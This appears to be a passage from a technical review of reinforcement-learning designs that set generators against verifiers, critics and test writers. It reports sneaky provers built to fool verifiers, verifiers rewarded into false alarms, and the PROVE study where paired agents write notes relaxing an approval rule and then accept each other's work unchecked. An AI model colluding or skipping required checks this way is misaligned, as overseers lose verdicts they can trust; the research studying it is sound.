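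Only the sneaky prover is opposed to the verifier, since the helpful prover and the verifier both do well when correct solutions score highly. In the small game, the verifier has less reason to check as the generator becomes more honest. The sneaky prover prevents this by supplying new bluffs however honest the helpful prover becomes. The verifier also starts each round from its original weights, so it can't drift with the prover across rounds.

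Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training new sneaky provers that shared no weights with the helpful one. The attacks needed more training steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. Against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the first round. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained exploitable until the fifth round. The tests covered three reward rules for the attacker, so they don't rule out other kinds of attack.

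The relative size of the two models mattered. Training was unstable when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover. When the two were the same size, later verifiers didn't become harder to fool, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict the mistakes of a similar model. Designs that build both roles from one model may have the same problem, although Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

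The researchers also asked people to judge solutions within 45 seconds. Solutions from a prover trained only for correctness became harder to judge, and many were unintelligible by late in training. The helpful prover's solutions stayed about as easy to judge as the original model's. It solved more problems than the original model but fewer than the prover trained only for correctness. People got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, but this comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

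All of this depends on labelled answers, which are used to train the verifier and to check whether each prover has done what its role requires. Kirchner and colleagues left the problem of training without a full set of labels to future work.

### A critic that names one fault

*RLAC* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic, uses opposed rewards for texts with too many claims to check one by one. The generator writes a short biography. A second model, the critic, names one fact in it that is probably wrong, and an outside validator checks that fact against Wikipedia. If the fact is wrong, the critic earns 1 and the generator earns 0. If it is right, the generator earns 1 and the critic earns 0. The critic also earns 0 for naming a fact that the biography doesn't contain.

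Write $R(s,a,c)$ for the result of check $c$ on answer $a$ to prompt $s$, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. An answer is completely right only if it passes the check it is most likely to fail, so the training goal is

$$\max_{\text{generator}}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;\mathbb{E}\,[R(s,a,c)]$$

With a perfect critic, one check per answer would be enough. But a weaker critic may pick a correct fact to check in a biography full of errors, and the generator then gets full reward for the biography.

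Training with the critic raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9% in eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The share dipped to 64.1% early in training, while the critic was still learning which facts to question. Checking every fact during training reached 86.7% and took 438,949 validator calls, compared with 76,800 for the critic.

To find out what each part contributed, the researchers froze the critic in one run and replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones in another. The table gives the average number of facts per biography for a 4-billion-parameter model.

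| Training | Right facts | Wrong facts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic, real verdicts | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic, real verdicts | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

Random verdicts removed the benefit completely, so opposed rewards did not help here without a reliable judge. Training the critic made much less difference, and the generator trained against a frozen critic had a slightly higher share of correct facts. *RLAC* attributes this to the generator avoiding errors by writing less, since it also wrote fewer correct facts than before training.

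The share of questioned facts that were actually right is better evidence for training the critic. Before long, about 81% of the facts that the frozen critic questioned were right, which is roughly what it would have got by picking facts at random, since 82.5% of all the facts were right. For the trained critic, the share was about 60% by the sixteenth round, so it was still finding errors much more often than chance.

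*RLAC* also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code, with a critic that proposed test cases. The share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while a trained critic's stayed above 39%. The generator paired with the frozen critic solved 92.1% of HumanEval, a standard set of 164 problems, and the one paired with the trained critic solved 93.3%, a difference of about two problems. The reduction in testing was a clearer gain. *RLAC* averaged 56.6 across several benchmarks, compared with 55.9 for a method that ran a fixed set of tests on every program, but it ran only 192,000 tests, compared with 7.86 million.

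### A critic that compares answers with an expert's

For poems, where there is no fact to look up or test to run, *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai and Provilkov, 2025) uses expert-written answers as the outside information. The critic sees a question with two answers, one from an expert and one from the generator, and decides which is better or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 if it chooses the expert's answer, and the generator gets 1 if the critic chooses the generator's. In a tie, each gets a fixed reward between 0 and 1.

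The tie option keeps the critic from having to guess when the two answers are equally good. Without it, and without an expert answer to compare against, training was unstable. But ties can also give the two roles a common interest again. When the critic picks a winner, the two rewards add up to 1. Suppose a tie gives each role 0.6. If the critic can only guess, each role gets 0.5 on average when it picks a winner, so both do better if it always declares a tie. The critic is still rewarded for finding differences, because picking a winner gives it more than 0.6 on average when it can identify the expert's answer more than 60% of the time. Making the two tie rewards add up to 1 or less would remove the joint gain.

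The generator and critic share one set of weights, which earlier experiments suggest is risky. Cai and Provilkov also keep some of the generator's old answers in the critic's training data so that it still recognises earlier weaknesses. They report steady improvement without collapse. The table compares their method, RARO, with the best alternative trained without a verifier. In Countdown, the model must write an arithmetic expression that equals 24, and DeepMath is a collection of harder mathematics problems. For poetry, the figures are how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

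| Task and model size | Before training | Best alternative | RARO | Trained with a true verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

The mathematics results are the strongest evidence against collusion, because the answers were scored by an exact checker that took no part in training. A generator and critic that had only learned to collude wouldn't have gained 13 points on DeepMath. However, RARO still trails training with a true verifier by nearly 9 points at that size. The critic is rewarded for telling the expert's answer from the generator's, and it may sometimes do this by style instead of correctness. Poetry has no exact checker, so the result there also depends on how GPT-5 judges the poems.

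### Test writers against programmers

Programming suits opposed goals well because a failed test is hard to dispute if its expected output is right. The CURE and CoVer methods described earlier reward tests for separating good programs from bad ones, but their program writers never have to pass the generated tests. *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) introduces UTRL, a method that puts the two goals in direct opposition. One model writes a set of tests and earns reward when programs fail them, while another writes programs and earns reward when they pass.

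A reference solution, which is a program known to be right, first removes every test whose expected output is wrong. The programmer's reward is the share of the remaining tests that its program passes. The test writer's reward has two parts:

$$r = \lambda\,\frac{\text{programs that fail a valid test}}{\text{programs sampled}} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\text{valid tests}}{\max(\text{tests written},\,\tau)}$$

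$\tau$ is the minimum number of tests the developer wants. Without it, a test writer could earn the full second part with a single trivial test.

Suppose the model writes five tests, of which three are valid, and they catch four of six programs. With $\tau = 8$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the reward is $0.5 \times 4/6 + 0.5 \times 3/8 \approx 0.52$. Eight valid but trivial tests that catch nothing would earn 0.50, and the programmer would get the maximum score. In this example, the reward for valid tests almost cancels the model's incentive to oppose the programmer, so the choice of $\lambda$ matters a great deal.

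Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way. Using its tests to choose the best of several programs raised accuracy 3.1 times as much as using the untrained model's tests. It also wrote better tests than GPT-4.1 and than the same model trained to imitate ground-truth tests. The programmer, which learned from generated tests, ended up about as good as one trained on ground-truth tests. This result bears most on collusion, because the programmer should have written worse programs if the two models had settled on easy tests. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the method still depends on reference solutions.

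*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains only the test writer. After it writes a test for a buggy program, the system samples programs from GPT-4o-mini until it finds one that passes the test but fails tests written by people. That program becomes the next training example. The programs get harder as the test writer improves, but GPT-4o-mini is never trained, so the two models can't adapt to each other.

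Li, Dai and colleagues also ran the same training without the search for harder programs. Before training, 14.4% of the tests written by a 7-billion-parameter model were valid and exposed the bug. This rose to 34.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning and to 37.0% when the harder programs were added, a difference of about 27 bugs on a test set of 911 programs. With a 3-billion-parameter model, adding the harder programs raised the rate by 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary reinforcement learning with a well-chosen reward, and the adversarial search contributed a smaller part.

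A weak test writer may learn nothing from an adversarial reward, because it is rewarded only when a test is valid and exposes a bug, which a small model hardly ever manages at first. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, therefore split training into two stages. First, the model is rewarded for any test that agrees with the reference solution. Once about 75% of its tests do, it is rewarded only for tests that also make a given wrong program fail. The wrong programs come from the model's own recent attempts, so the targets change as it improves.

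With a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of problems solved in one attempt on the TACO programming benchmark rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. Using the model's own tests to select the best of 16 programs raised it to 35.4%. A model fine-tuned on a fixed set of similar examples reached 18.9% in one attempt and 27.3% with selection. Training with just the first kind of reward, on the same computing budget, gave only modest gains from selection. But the program writer's reward came from the dataset's tests throughout, so the two roles never competed over the same verdict.

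### Verifiers that invent faults

A verifier that earns reward for finding faults may report faults that don't exist. A test writer can do this by giving a wrong expected output, which makes correct programs appear to fail. Li, Dai and colleagues saw this tendency when they tried different rewards without the adversary. In one run, the model could earn reward for a difficult input even if it got the expected output wrong. With the outputs corrected, 62.6% of its tests would have exposed a bug, but only 44.7% of the outputs it wrote were correct. When it earned reward only for valid tests that exposed a bug, 67.7% of its outputs were correct. Under both rewards, about 30% of the tests were valid and exposed a bug, so the looser reward added false alarms without finding more bugs.

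False alarms also weaken selection with generated tests. Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee, much like the one behind CURE's reward, that holds only if more tests validly catch a given wrong program than have a wrong expected output. If 40% of tests catch the wrong program and 10% have wrong expected outputs, adding tests helps. If 50% have wrong expected outputs, the guarantee no longer holds, even though the tests catch just as many real bugs.

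A reference solution removes invented faults of this kind. A developer without one can compare how several programs behave on the same input. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes the ACE framework, which favours test inputs that make some programs fail while others still run. This screens out malformed inputs that crash every program, but an input that the problem disallows might crash only some of them and so still be favoured.

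Even an exact check on every claimed fault doesn't always prevent false accusations. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge short Python functions, half of which had a planted bug. A model could call a function correct and earn a fixed reward $b$, whether or not the verdict was true. Or it could call the function buggy and supply an input meant to expose the bug, earning $r$ if the input worked and nothing if it didn't. If such an input works on a buggy function with probability $p$, an honest report earns $pr$ on average and a false approval always earns $b$, so the ratio $pr/b$ measures how strongly the rewards favor reporting bugs.

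When this ratio is too far below 1, the model learns to approve everything, but raising it too far makes the model reject many correct functions. At a ratio of 2, two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters recognised correct functions about as often as before training. At 3, they recognised only 45% and 52% of them, even though calling a correct function wrong could never earn a reward.

Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to updates spreading between prompts, since rewarding "buggy" on a buggy function also makes "buggy" more likely on correct ones. A simple expected-value calculation suggests the same effect. If a model assigns probability $q$ to a function having a bug, calling it buggy gives an average reward of $qpr$. At a ratio of 3, that exceeds $b$ whenever $q$ is above one third, so answering "buggy" has the higher expected reward even when the function is probably correct. At a ratio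 of 2, $q$ would need to be above one half. A verifier rewarded too heavily for finding bugs may therefore raise false alarms simply because it is uncertain.

Written criticism is harder to check than a failing input. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a verifier to read mathematical proofs, list their faults and give each proof a score. The verifier earned reward for matching the scores that human experts had given the training proofs. The reward didn't depend on the list of faults, so the verifier could match a low score while listing faults that weren't there. DeepSeek then trained another model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults existed and justified the score, and made the verifier's reward depend on this judgement as well as on the score.

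The meta-verifier rated the fault lists higher after this training, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the ratings are weak evidence, because the verifier was trained to earn high ratings from that same model. The meta-verifier can have blind spots too, and another model added to check it would have the same problem. DeepSeek trained the meta-verifier on expert labels, so this design also depends on an outside source of truth.

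### What the experiments compare

The best-controlled test of opposed goals would train the same pair of models twice on the same data, rewarding the verifier for acceptance in one run and for justified rejections in the other. A separate judge would then measure how far each pair's training reward exceeded its true reward. None of the main comparisons in these studies was set up this way.

| Study | Source of truth | Main comparison |
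|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Labelled answers | A prover trained only for correctness |
| *RLAC* | Wikipedia for biographies, a reference program for code | A frozen critic, and random verdicts |
| Cai and Provilkov | Expert answers | Other ways of learning from the same answers |
| Lee and colleagues (UTRL) | Reference solutions | Imitating ground-truth tests |
| Li, Dai and colleagues (ATGen) | Reference solutions and human-written tests | The same training without harder programs |
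| Xu and colleagues | Reference solutions and dataset tests | Rewarding valid tests only, and training each role alone |

*RLAC*, ATGen and the two-stage method of Xu and colleagues come closest to testing this, because each has a run that removes the adversarial part and keeps most of the rest. Those runs suggest that an adaptive opponent helps somewhat. But a frozen critic or a verifier rewarded for valid tests is not the same baseline as a verifier rewarded for approving the generator's output. The other studies mostly report that one whole method scored better than another, so any part of the method could have caused the gain.

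The source of truth is the hardest of these ingredients to separate from the rest, because every design in the table supplied the pair with labels, references or expert answers. The random verdicts in *RLAC* show what can happen when that information is missing. Labels might have prevented most of the collusion even if both roles had been rewarded for approval. The experiments do support using opposed goals to decide where to apply a limited number of outside checks, as *RLAC* did with its validator.

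A verifier can also improve its score against one opponent by learning that opponent's habits. *LLM-Based Test Generation* recommends freezing a trained test writer and evaluating it on new problems, using independently collected errors and programs from other model families. Kirchner and colleagues similarly attacked their verifiers with newly trained provers, but these came from the same model family as the provers used in training.

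## What do unequal penalties and unequal information add?

A verifier whose objective opposes the generator's still needs a confidence threshold for accepting answers. A developer can shift that threshold by penalizing wrong acceptances more or less heavily than wrong rejections. The developer can also control what each role sees, for instance by requiring evidence before an approval or by hiding persuasive text from the verifier.

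### Penalties set an acceptance threshold

Suppose a verifier loses $a$ for accepting a wrong answer and $b$ for rejecting a right one. If it thinks an answer is right with probability $q$, accepting costs it $(1-q)a$ on average and rejecting costs it $qb$. Accepting is cheaper when

$$q > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

With equal penalties, the verifier should accept any answer that is more likely right than wrong. If the penalty for a false acceptance is three times the penalty for a false rejection, the verifier should accept only when $q$, the probability that the answer is right, is above 3/4.

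In a hypothetical example, a verifier grades 100 answers, of which 60 are right. It gives 40 of the 100 a 90% chance of being right, another 30 a 60% chance, and the last 30 a 20% chance, and these estimates are accurate.

| Penalties ($a$ to $b$) | Accepts above | Accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 70 | 16 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 40 | 4 | 24 | 0.50 |
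| 10 to 1 | 91% | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

Penalizing false positives three times as heavily as false negatives, instead of equally, cuts the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 23% to 10%. Youden's index stays the same because the verifier has no more information about the answers, so it makes fewer false positives but more false negatives. This may still be worthwhile, because only a false positive can reward a generator for a wrong answer.

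At a penalty ratio of 10 to 1, no answer reaches the threshold, so the verifier rejects everything and the generator learns nothing. The highest usable ratio depends on the verifier's top estimate. Here that is 90%, so the ratio has to stay below 9 to 1. Weak verifiers most need strictness, but their top estimates are lower, so the ratio has to be lower too.

The threshold also doesn't catch errors the verifier makes confidently. If a certain phrase makes the verifier 95% sure that a wrong answer is correct, the answer passes whether the penalties are 3 to 1 or 1 to 1. A heavier penalty helps with such an error only if training includes labelled examples of it.

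### A mild penalty with no answer key

*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses an unequal penalty in TTRL-CoCoV, a method that trains a model on mathematics problems without an answer key. The generator and verifier share one set of weights. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem, and the next step depends on how many share the most common final answer.

- If at least 60% agree, the common answer becomes the label for training both roles. The generator also earns a small bonus for right solutions of unusual length, which keeps it from settling on one template.
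- If 40% to 60% agree, the common answer trains only the generator.
- If fewer than 40% agree, the verifier checks each of the five most common answers eight times. Among those that it approves more than half the time, the one with the most solutions behind it becomes the label. If it approves none, the method skips the problem.

The verifier earns 1 for a verdict that matches the label. It loses 0.8 for accepting an answer that the label marks as wrong, and 0.3 for rejecting the one marked as right. A ratio of 0.8 to 0.3 suggests a threshold of about 73%, but that calculation leaves out the reward for correct verdicts. Compared with a correct verdict, a false acceptance costs 1.8 and a false rejection 1.3, so the threshold is

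$$\frac{1.8}{1.8 + 1.3} \approx 58\%$$

This is only slightly stricter than equal penalties.

Li and colleagues compared equal and unequal penalties by tracking the verifier's false positive ratio, which fell to about 0.6 with unequal penalties and stayed higher with equal ones. They didn't compare the accuracy of the generator's answers, so we don't know whether the extra strictness improved them. On the hardest problems, the label depends on the verifier's own votes. A "false positive" there is an acceptance that disagrees with the label, so if the label is wrong, the verifier is penalized for accepting a correct answer.

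With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the full method averaged 42.5% accuracy across six benchmarks, compared with 32.7% for training on the most common answer alone. But the verifier may not account for most of that gain. In an ablation on five benchmarks, removing the length bonus lowered average accuracy from 42.3% to 37.0%. Removing the verifier as well lowered it only to 35.8%, and accuracy on two of the five benchmarks went up.

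Another run kept the verifier but froze it. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, was 9.8%, compared with 18.2% when the verifier trained alongside the generator. Freezing the judge helped in Chen and Pan's image experiments, so the better choice seems to depend on where the verifier's labels come from. In this experiment, many came from problems on which most of the 64 solutions agreed, and those labels were usually right.

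### Learning only from rejections

A developer can also keep the verifier unchanged and adjust how much each verdict counts in the generator's training. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that many quick checks are reliable only when they reject an answer. A program can pass a few tests and still be wrong, but failing a valid test proves that it is wrong.

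They measured this on answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before training. For the programming problems in TACO, LiveCodeBench and CodeContests, the check was the small set of public tests that comes with each problem. For the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, a program checked the format and some of the constraints. For the hard mathematics and science problems in OlympiadBench, the model looked for errors in its own answers.

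| Problems | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Share of wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| CodeContests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| ZebraLogic | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

The 100% figures follow from the design, because a right answer has to pass these checks if the tests themselves are valid. The last row shows that a verifier whose rejections are reliable can still be poor overall. The model was nearly always right when it rejected its own answers, but it did so so rarely that its $J$ works out to about 0.12.

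Unlike GRPO, Negative-Only Policy Optimization, or NOPO, gives accepted answers no direct reward and only makes rejected answers less likely. For a rejected answer, let $\rho$ be its current probability divided by its probability under a fixed reference copy of the model. The loss is

$$L = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\rho^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a setting that controls how sharply the pressure falls off. The strength of the push against the answer is

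$$\frac{2\rho^{\beta}}{1+\rho^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the push is 1 when the answer is as likely as it was originally, and 0.2 when its probability has fallen to a ninth of its original value. Training therefore pushes less on answers that have already become rare.

NOPO then multiplies each push by the share of the group that the check accepted. If it accepted 4 answers out of 16, the push on each of the other 12 is a quarter as strong. If it accepted none, the model doesn't learn from that group. Making 16 failures less likely wouldn't show which answers should become more likely, and the model might produce new failures instead.

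This design doesn't stop false positives from spreading. When rejected answers become less likely, others must become more likely, including some wrong answers that the check accepts. NOPO removes the direct reward for these wrong answers but doesn't penalize them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that negative evidence shows what to avoid but not where the probability should go.

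The next table shows the same model's results on CodeContests. A problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is right.

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

With a single attempt, GRPO did far better than NOPO, which barely improved on the untrained model. With many attempts, NOPO did better because it keeps a wider range of solutions, while GRPO concentrates on a few kinds. Across all five sets of problems, NOPO averaged 52.9% with 16 attempts, compared with 48.9% for GRPO.

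How useful that is depends on whether anything can pick out the right attempt. Finding one right program among 512 is hard for a developer whose tests accept many wrong ones. The single-attempt result also weakens the case against rewarding acceptances, at least on this benchmark, because GRPO raised accuracy by 12 points even though about a fifth of the accepted programs were wrong. This fits the earlier finding that models often fail to exploit the scattered bugs that weak tests miss.

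NOPO also depends on having enough rejections. When an 8-billion-parameter model checked its own answers on OlympiadBench, it rejected only 9% of the wrong ones. This was the only one of ten results in which GRPO beat NOPO, by 77.0% to 76.5%.

### Two agents that stop checking

All of these methods assume that the verifier examines the answer. In *PROVE*, a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang introduced in 2026 and tested on ten models, the agents have a rule for exactly when they may approve something, but they learn to ignore it.

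Two copies of a model work together for ten episodes. In each episode, each agent uses software tools to solve its own task, such as analysing code or finding a record, and every tool call is logged. The agents exchange messages for five rounds, then accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received its partner's complete log. In the main version, each message is limited to 200 characters, so an agent can send about 1,000 characters over the five rounds. A log is usually between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, which is too long to send in full, so the rule requires both agents to reject.

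After each episode, the two agents learn whether their verdicts matched the truth and earn 10 points for each match. Each then writes a private note that stays in its memory. If the partner's work is right with probability $p$, accepting it unseen earns $10p$ points on average and rejecting it earns $10(1-p)$. The model that *PROVE* later trained solves about 87% of its tasks. At that rate, accepting unseen work, which breaks the rule, earns about 8.7 points on average, while rejecting it, as the rule requires, earns about 1.3.

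The agents learn this from experience. None of them accepts without the log in the first episode. After feedback marks a few of its rejections as wrong, an agent writes something like "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and then accepts. In Shi and colleagues' published records, 98 of 100 agents running Qwen3.6 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first broke it. Across the ten models, agents came to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs.

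*PROVE* counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept the work without checking the log. Most of the work accepted this way is correct, but skipping the check is harmful because the verdict no longer depends on any inspection, and the 13% of work that is wrong passes too. The weights don't change during the game, so the agents adapt only through what they remember.

Better models also collude. On ten of the task sequences, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks of any model (91.5%) and colluded in 82.0% of episodes, while Gemma 4 31B colluded least, in 14.0%. Greater skill increases the incentive to collude, because the more often a partner is right, the more often the feedback contradicts an agent that follows the rule.

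### Why a larger penalty is a poor fix

A developer might keep rewarding verdicts by outcome and add a penalty $\lambda$ for accepting wrong work. Suppose accepting earns $+1$ if the work is right and $-(1+\lambda)$ if it is wrong, while rejecting earns $-1$ if the work is right and $+1$ if it is wrong. An agent that hasn't seen the log can expect

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{accept:}\quad & p-(1-p)(1+\lambda)\\
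\text{reject:}\quad & (1-p)-p
\end{aligned}
$$

Rejecting pays better only if

$$\lambda > \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

The penalty $\lambda$ has to exceed 1.48/0.13, or about 11, at $p = 0.87$. It has to exceed 36 at $p = 0.95$ and 196 at $p = 0.99$. These values follow from the earlier acceptance threshold, with $a = 2+\lambda$ and $b = 2$. An agent whose only information is its partner's success rate will accept everything when that rate is above the threshold and reject everything when it is below.

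The right penalty therefore depends on how good the partner is, which varies between tasks and during training. A very large penalty also makes the updates erratic, because a few rare events dominate them.

*PROVE* avoids this by making the reward depend on whether the evidence arrived.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, work right | +1 | −1 |
| Log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
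| Log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting beats accepting for every value of $p$. With the log, a correct verdict earns more than a rejection without evidence, so an agent can't do best by rejecting everything. A program splits the log into 50-character pieces and counts it as received if at least 99% of them appear word for word in the partner's messages.

Training uses GRPO but compares each verdict only with the same agent's verdict in the same episode of other runs. If three of four runs accept without the log in episode three and the fourth rejects, the rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 0, and the rejection gets an advantage of +1.73. That advantage is the same even if the fourth run breaks the rule in every later episode. The reward for a message is the average reward of the two verdicts it can affect, which gives both agents a reason to send the log when they can. The reward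 for a private note is the reward of the agent's next verdict.

The tool calls that solve the agent's own task earn a separate reward for correctness, which they need because the same weights do both jobs. Without this reward, after four updates, task success was 80.8% and collusion was 25.0% in six-episode games. With it, task success was 86.7% and collusion was 8.3%.

### What the training changed

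Training used 192 six-episode games on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model. Some games used the short message limit, and others let the agents send the whole log. The table gives results on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Log too long to send** | | |
| Episodes in which both agents accept without it | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accept without it | 72.5% | 5.5% |
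| **Log can be sent** | | |
| Verdicts that accept correct work with the complete log | 40.5% | 50.5% |
| Verdicts that accept without the complete log | 47.5% | 33.0% |
| **Both settings** | | |
| Tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The feedback remained just as misleading. Over the ten episodes, the trained agents received feedback 164 times that a rejection without the log had been wrong, compared with 50 times for the untrained agents, because the trained agents rejected more often. After such feedback, the untrained agents wrote a note relaxing the rule 78% of the time and the trained agents 32%. When trained agents wrote such a note, they broke the rule in the next episode 9% of the time, compared with 72% for untrained agents.

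The effect carried over to a reworded rule and to message limits of 100 and 400 characters, where the trained agents colluded in at most 1.7% of episodes. It also carried over to pairings with an untrained agent, where the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts.

The 1.0% figure is easy to overvalue, however, because an agent that follows the rule rejects everything when the log can't arrive, including the 87% of work that is right. Its $J$ is zero, as it would be if it accepted everything. Training made the agents honest about not having checked, but without the log their verdicts still couldn't distinguish right work from wrong.

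The setting where agents can send the log is a better test of whether checking catches mistakes, and there training reduced acceptances of wrong work only from 18 to 15 out of 200 verdicts. Many agents evidently received the log and still missed the error. Across both settings, acceptances of wrong work fell from 39 to 16 out of 400, but most of that drop came from the setting without the log, where they fell from 21 to 1.

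The evidence check also makes mistakes. When the log could be sent, about 36% of the trained agents' apparent violations came after a complete log that the program didn't recognise because its text format was slightly different. Another 27% came after at least 90% of the log had been sent. The remaining violations make up about 12% of all verdicts in that setting.

*PROVE* tests one game with pairs of agents and one kind of rule. The method needs a program, outside the agents' control, that can check whether the required evidence arrived. It would suit a rule such as "approve code only after the tests pass", but not one where deciding what counts as evidence takes judgement. *PROVE* also doesn't train the agents with a large outcome penalty instead of the evidence reward. The experiments therefore show only that the evidence reward works, and the argument for rewarding evidence over outcomes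 depends on the derivation.

### Showing the verifier less

*PROVE* requires the verifier to receive the generator's full working, whereas the verifier in TTRL-CoCoV sees only the problem and a proposed final answer. It substitutes the answer back into the problem to look for a contradiction.

Li and colleagues withheld the solution text from the verifier mainly to save computation, but doing so also prevents one kind of cheating. When Rentschler and Roberts trained a model on its own verdicts, the solutions filled up with assurances that the answer was correct. Such assurances can't influence a verifier that never reads them. The generator can still fool the verifier with a wrong number that looks plausible, but a number gives it much less room to mislead than a page of argument.

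Because the verifier sees only the final answer, it can't tell a sound solution from a faulty one that happens to reach the right number. Li and colleagues name this as a limitation for mathematical proofs, where the reasoning itself needs checking. Substitution also requires a problem whose answer can be tested against its conditions, which rules out essays because they have no final answer separate from the text.

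The two designs conflict less than they seem to. The log in *PROVE* records what the tools did, and a program confirms that it arrived unaltered. A written solution is the generator's own account of its work, and training can shape it to please the verifier. Withholding the solution therefore makes it harder for the generator to persuade the verifier, and the verifier still has the log as evidence.

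### One player with part of the input missing

When a task has no known answer, unequal information can also create a question that has one. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this for summaries and stories with SpyRL, a method based on a party game in which players try to spot a spy. Five players, all running the same model, receive a document to summarise. Four get the whole text, and the spy gets a copy with a continuous 20% masked. All five write a summary, read one another's, and vote on who had the incomplete text.

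A voter earns 1 for naming the spy and 0 otherwise. The game assigns the spy, so every vote has a known correct answer, even though nobody can say exactly how good a summary is. A voter gains nothing from leniency, which rules out the collapse seen in self-grading models, where the model approves every answer.

The writers earn reward by avoiding votes. Let $m_s$ be the number of votes against the spy, $m_i$ the number against another player $i$, and $\bar m$ the average number against the four players with the full text. Then

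$$r_s = -\beta\,(m_s-\bar m), \qquad r_i = \frac{\beta}{4}(m_s-\bar m) - \lambda\,(m_i-\bar m)$$

where $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are positive settings. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes and one other player gets two. The average $\bar m$ is 0.5, so the spy earns −2.5, the other suspect −0.875, and the remaining three players 1.125 each. These rewards add up to zero, as they always do under this formula, so the writers can't all gain by writing worse summaries together.

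That sum doesn't include the voters, though. Voters and fully informed writers both gain when the group catches the spy, so both benefit from anything that exposes the spy. A summary packed with specific details would show that its writer had read the whole text, whether or not those details made the summary better.

The formula has another weakness, which grows as the voters improve. Every vote against a fully informed player is a mistake, so if all five voters always name the spy, the other four writers earn the same reward however good or bad their summaries are. Their rewards can differ only when voters make mistakes. Wang and colleagues alternate between training the writers and training the voters, and shift to the writers when spotting the spy becomes easy, which should help to keep some errors in the votes.

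The votes tracked quality to some extent. In 100 games each of summarising and story writing, GPT-4o tended to rank summaries and stories lower when they had received more votes. Human judges preferred stories from a trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to those from the untrained model in 80.0% of comparisons on one benchmark and 85.0% on another. Training also raised the model's ROUGE-L score on government reports, which measures overlap with a reference summary, from 30.2 to 36.7. The training used neither measure, so it is unlikely that the players had merely learned to win the game.

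A rubric-based judge remains a strong alternative. GPT-4o preferred SpyRL's stories to those of a model trained on GPT-4o's own rubric scores 48.9% and 48.2% of the time on the two benchmarks, though it may have favoured the model trained on its scores. SpyRL saved about $900 in judging fees.

What the players learn depends on the task they train on. In a mathematics version, they write and solve a problem based on a partly masked text. A model trained this way got worse at the other two tasks, summarizing and writing stories. GPT-4o preferred its summaries to the untrained model's in only 42% to 46% of comparisons, and its stories in 41%.

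### Questions that must be answerable from documents

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses unequal information to keep a proposer from setting impossible questions. The proposer receives a known answer, such as a person's name, searches a collection of documents and writes a question that should lead to that answer. A solver, the same model with a different prompt, must find the answer through its own searches. The proposer's reward is the share of the solver's attempts that fail.

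Under that reward alone, the highest-scoring question is one that nobody can answer. Before a question enters training, the model therefore tries to answer it without searching, using the documents that the proposer found. If it fails, the system discards the question. The model starts the real attempt without those documents, so a good question is easy to answer with them and hard to answer without them.

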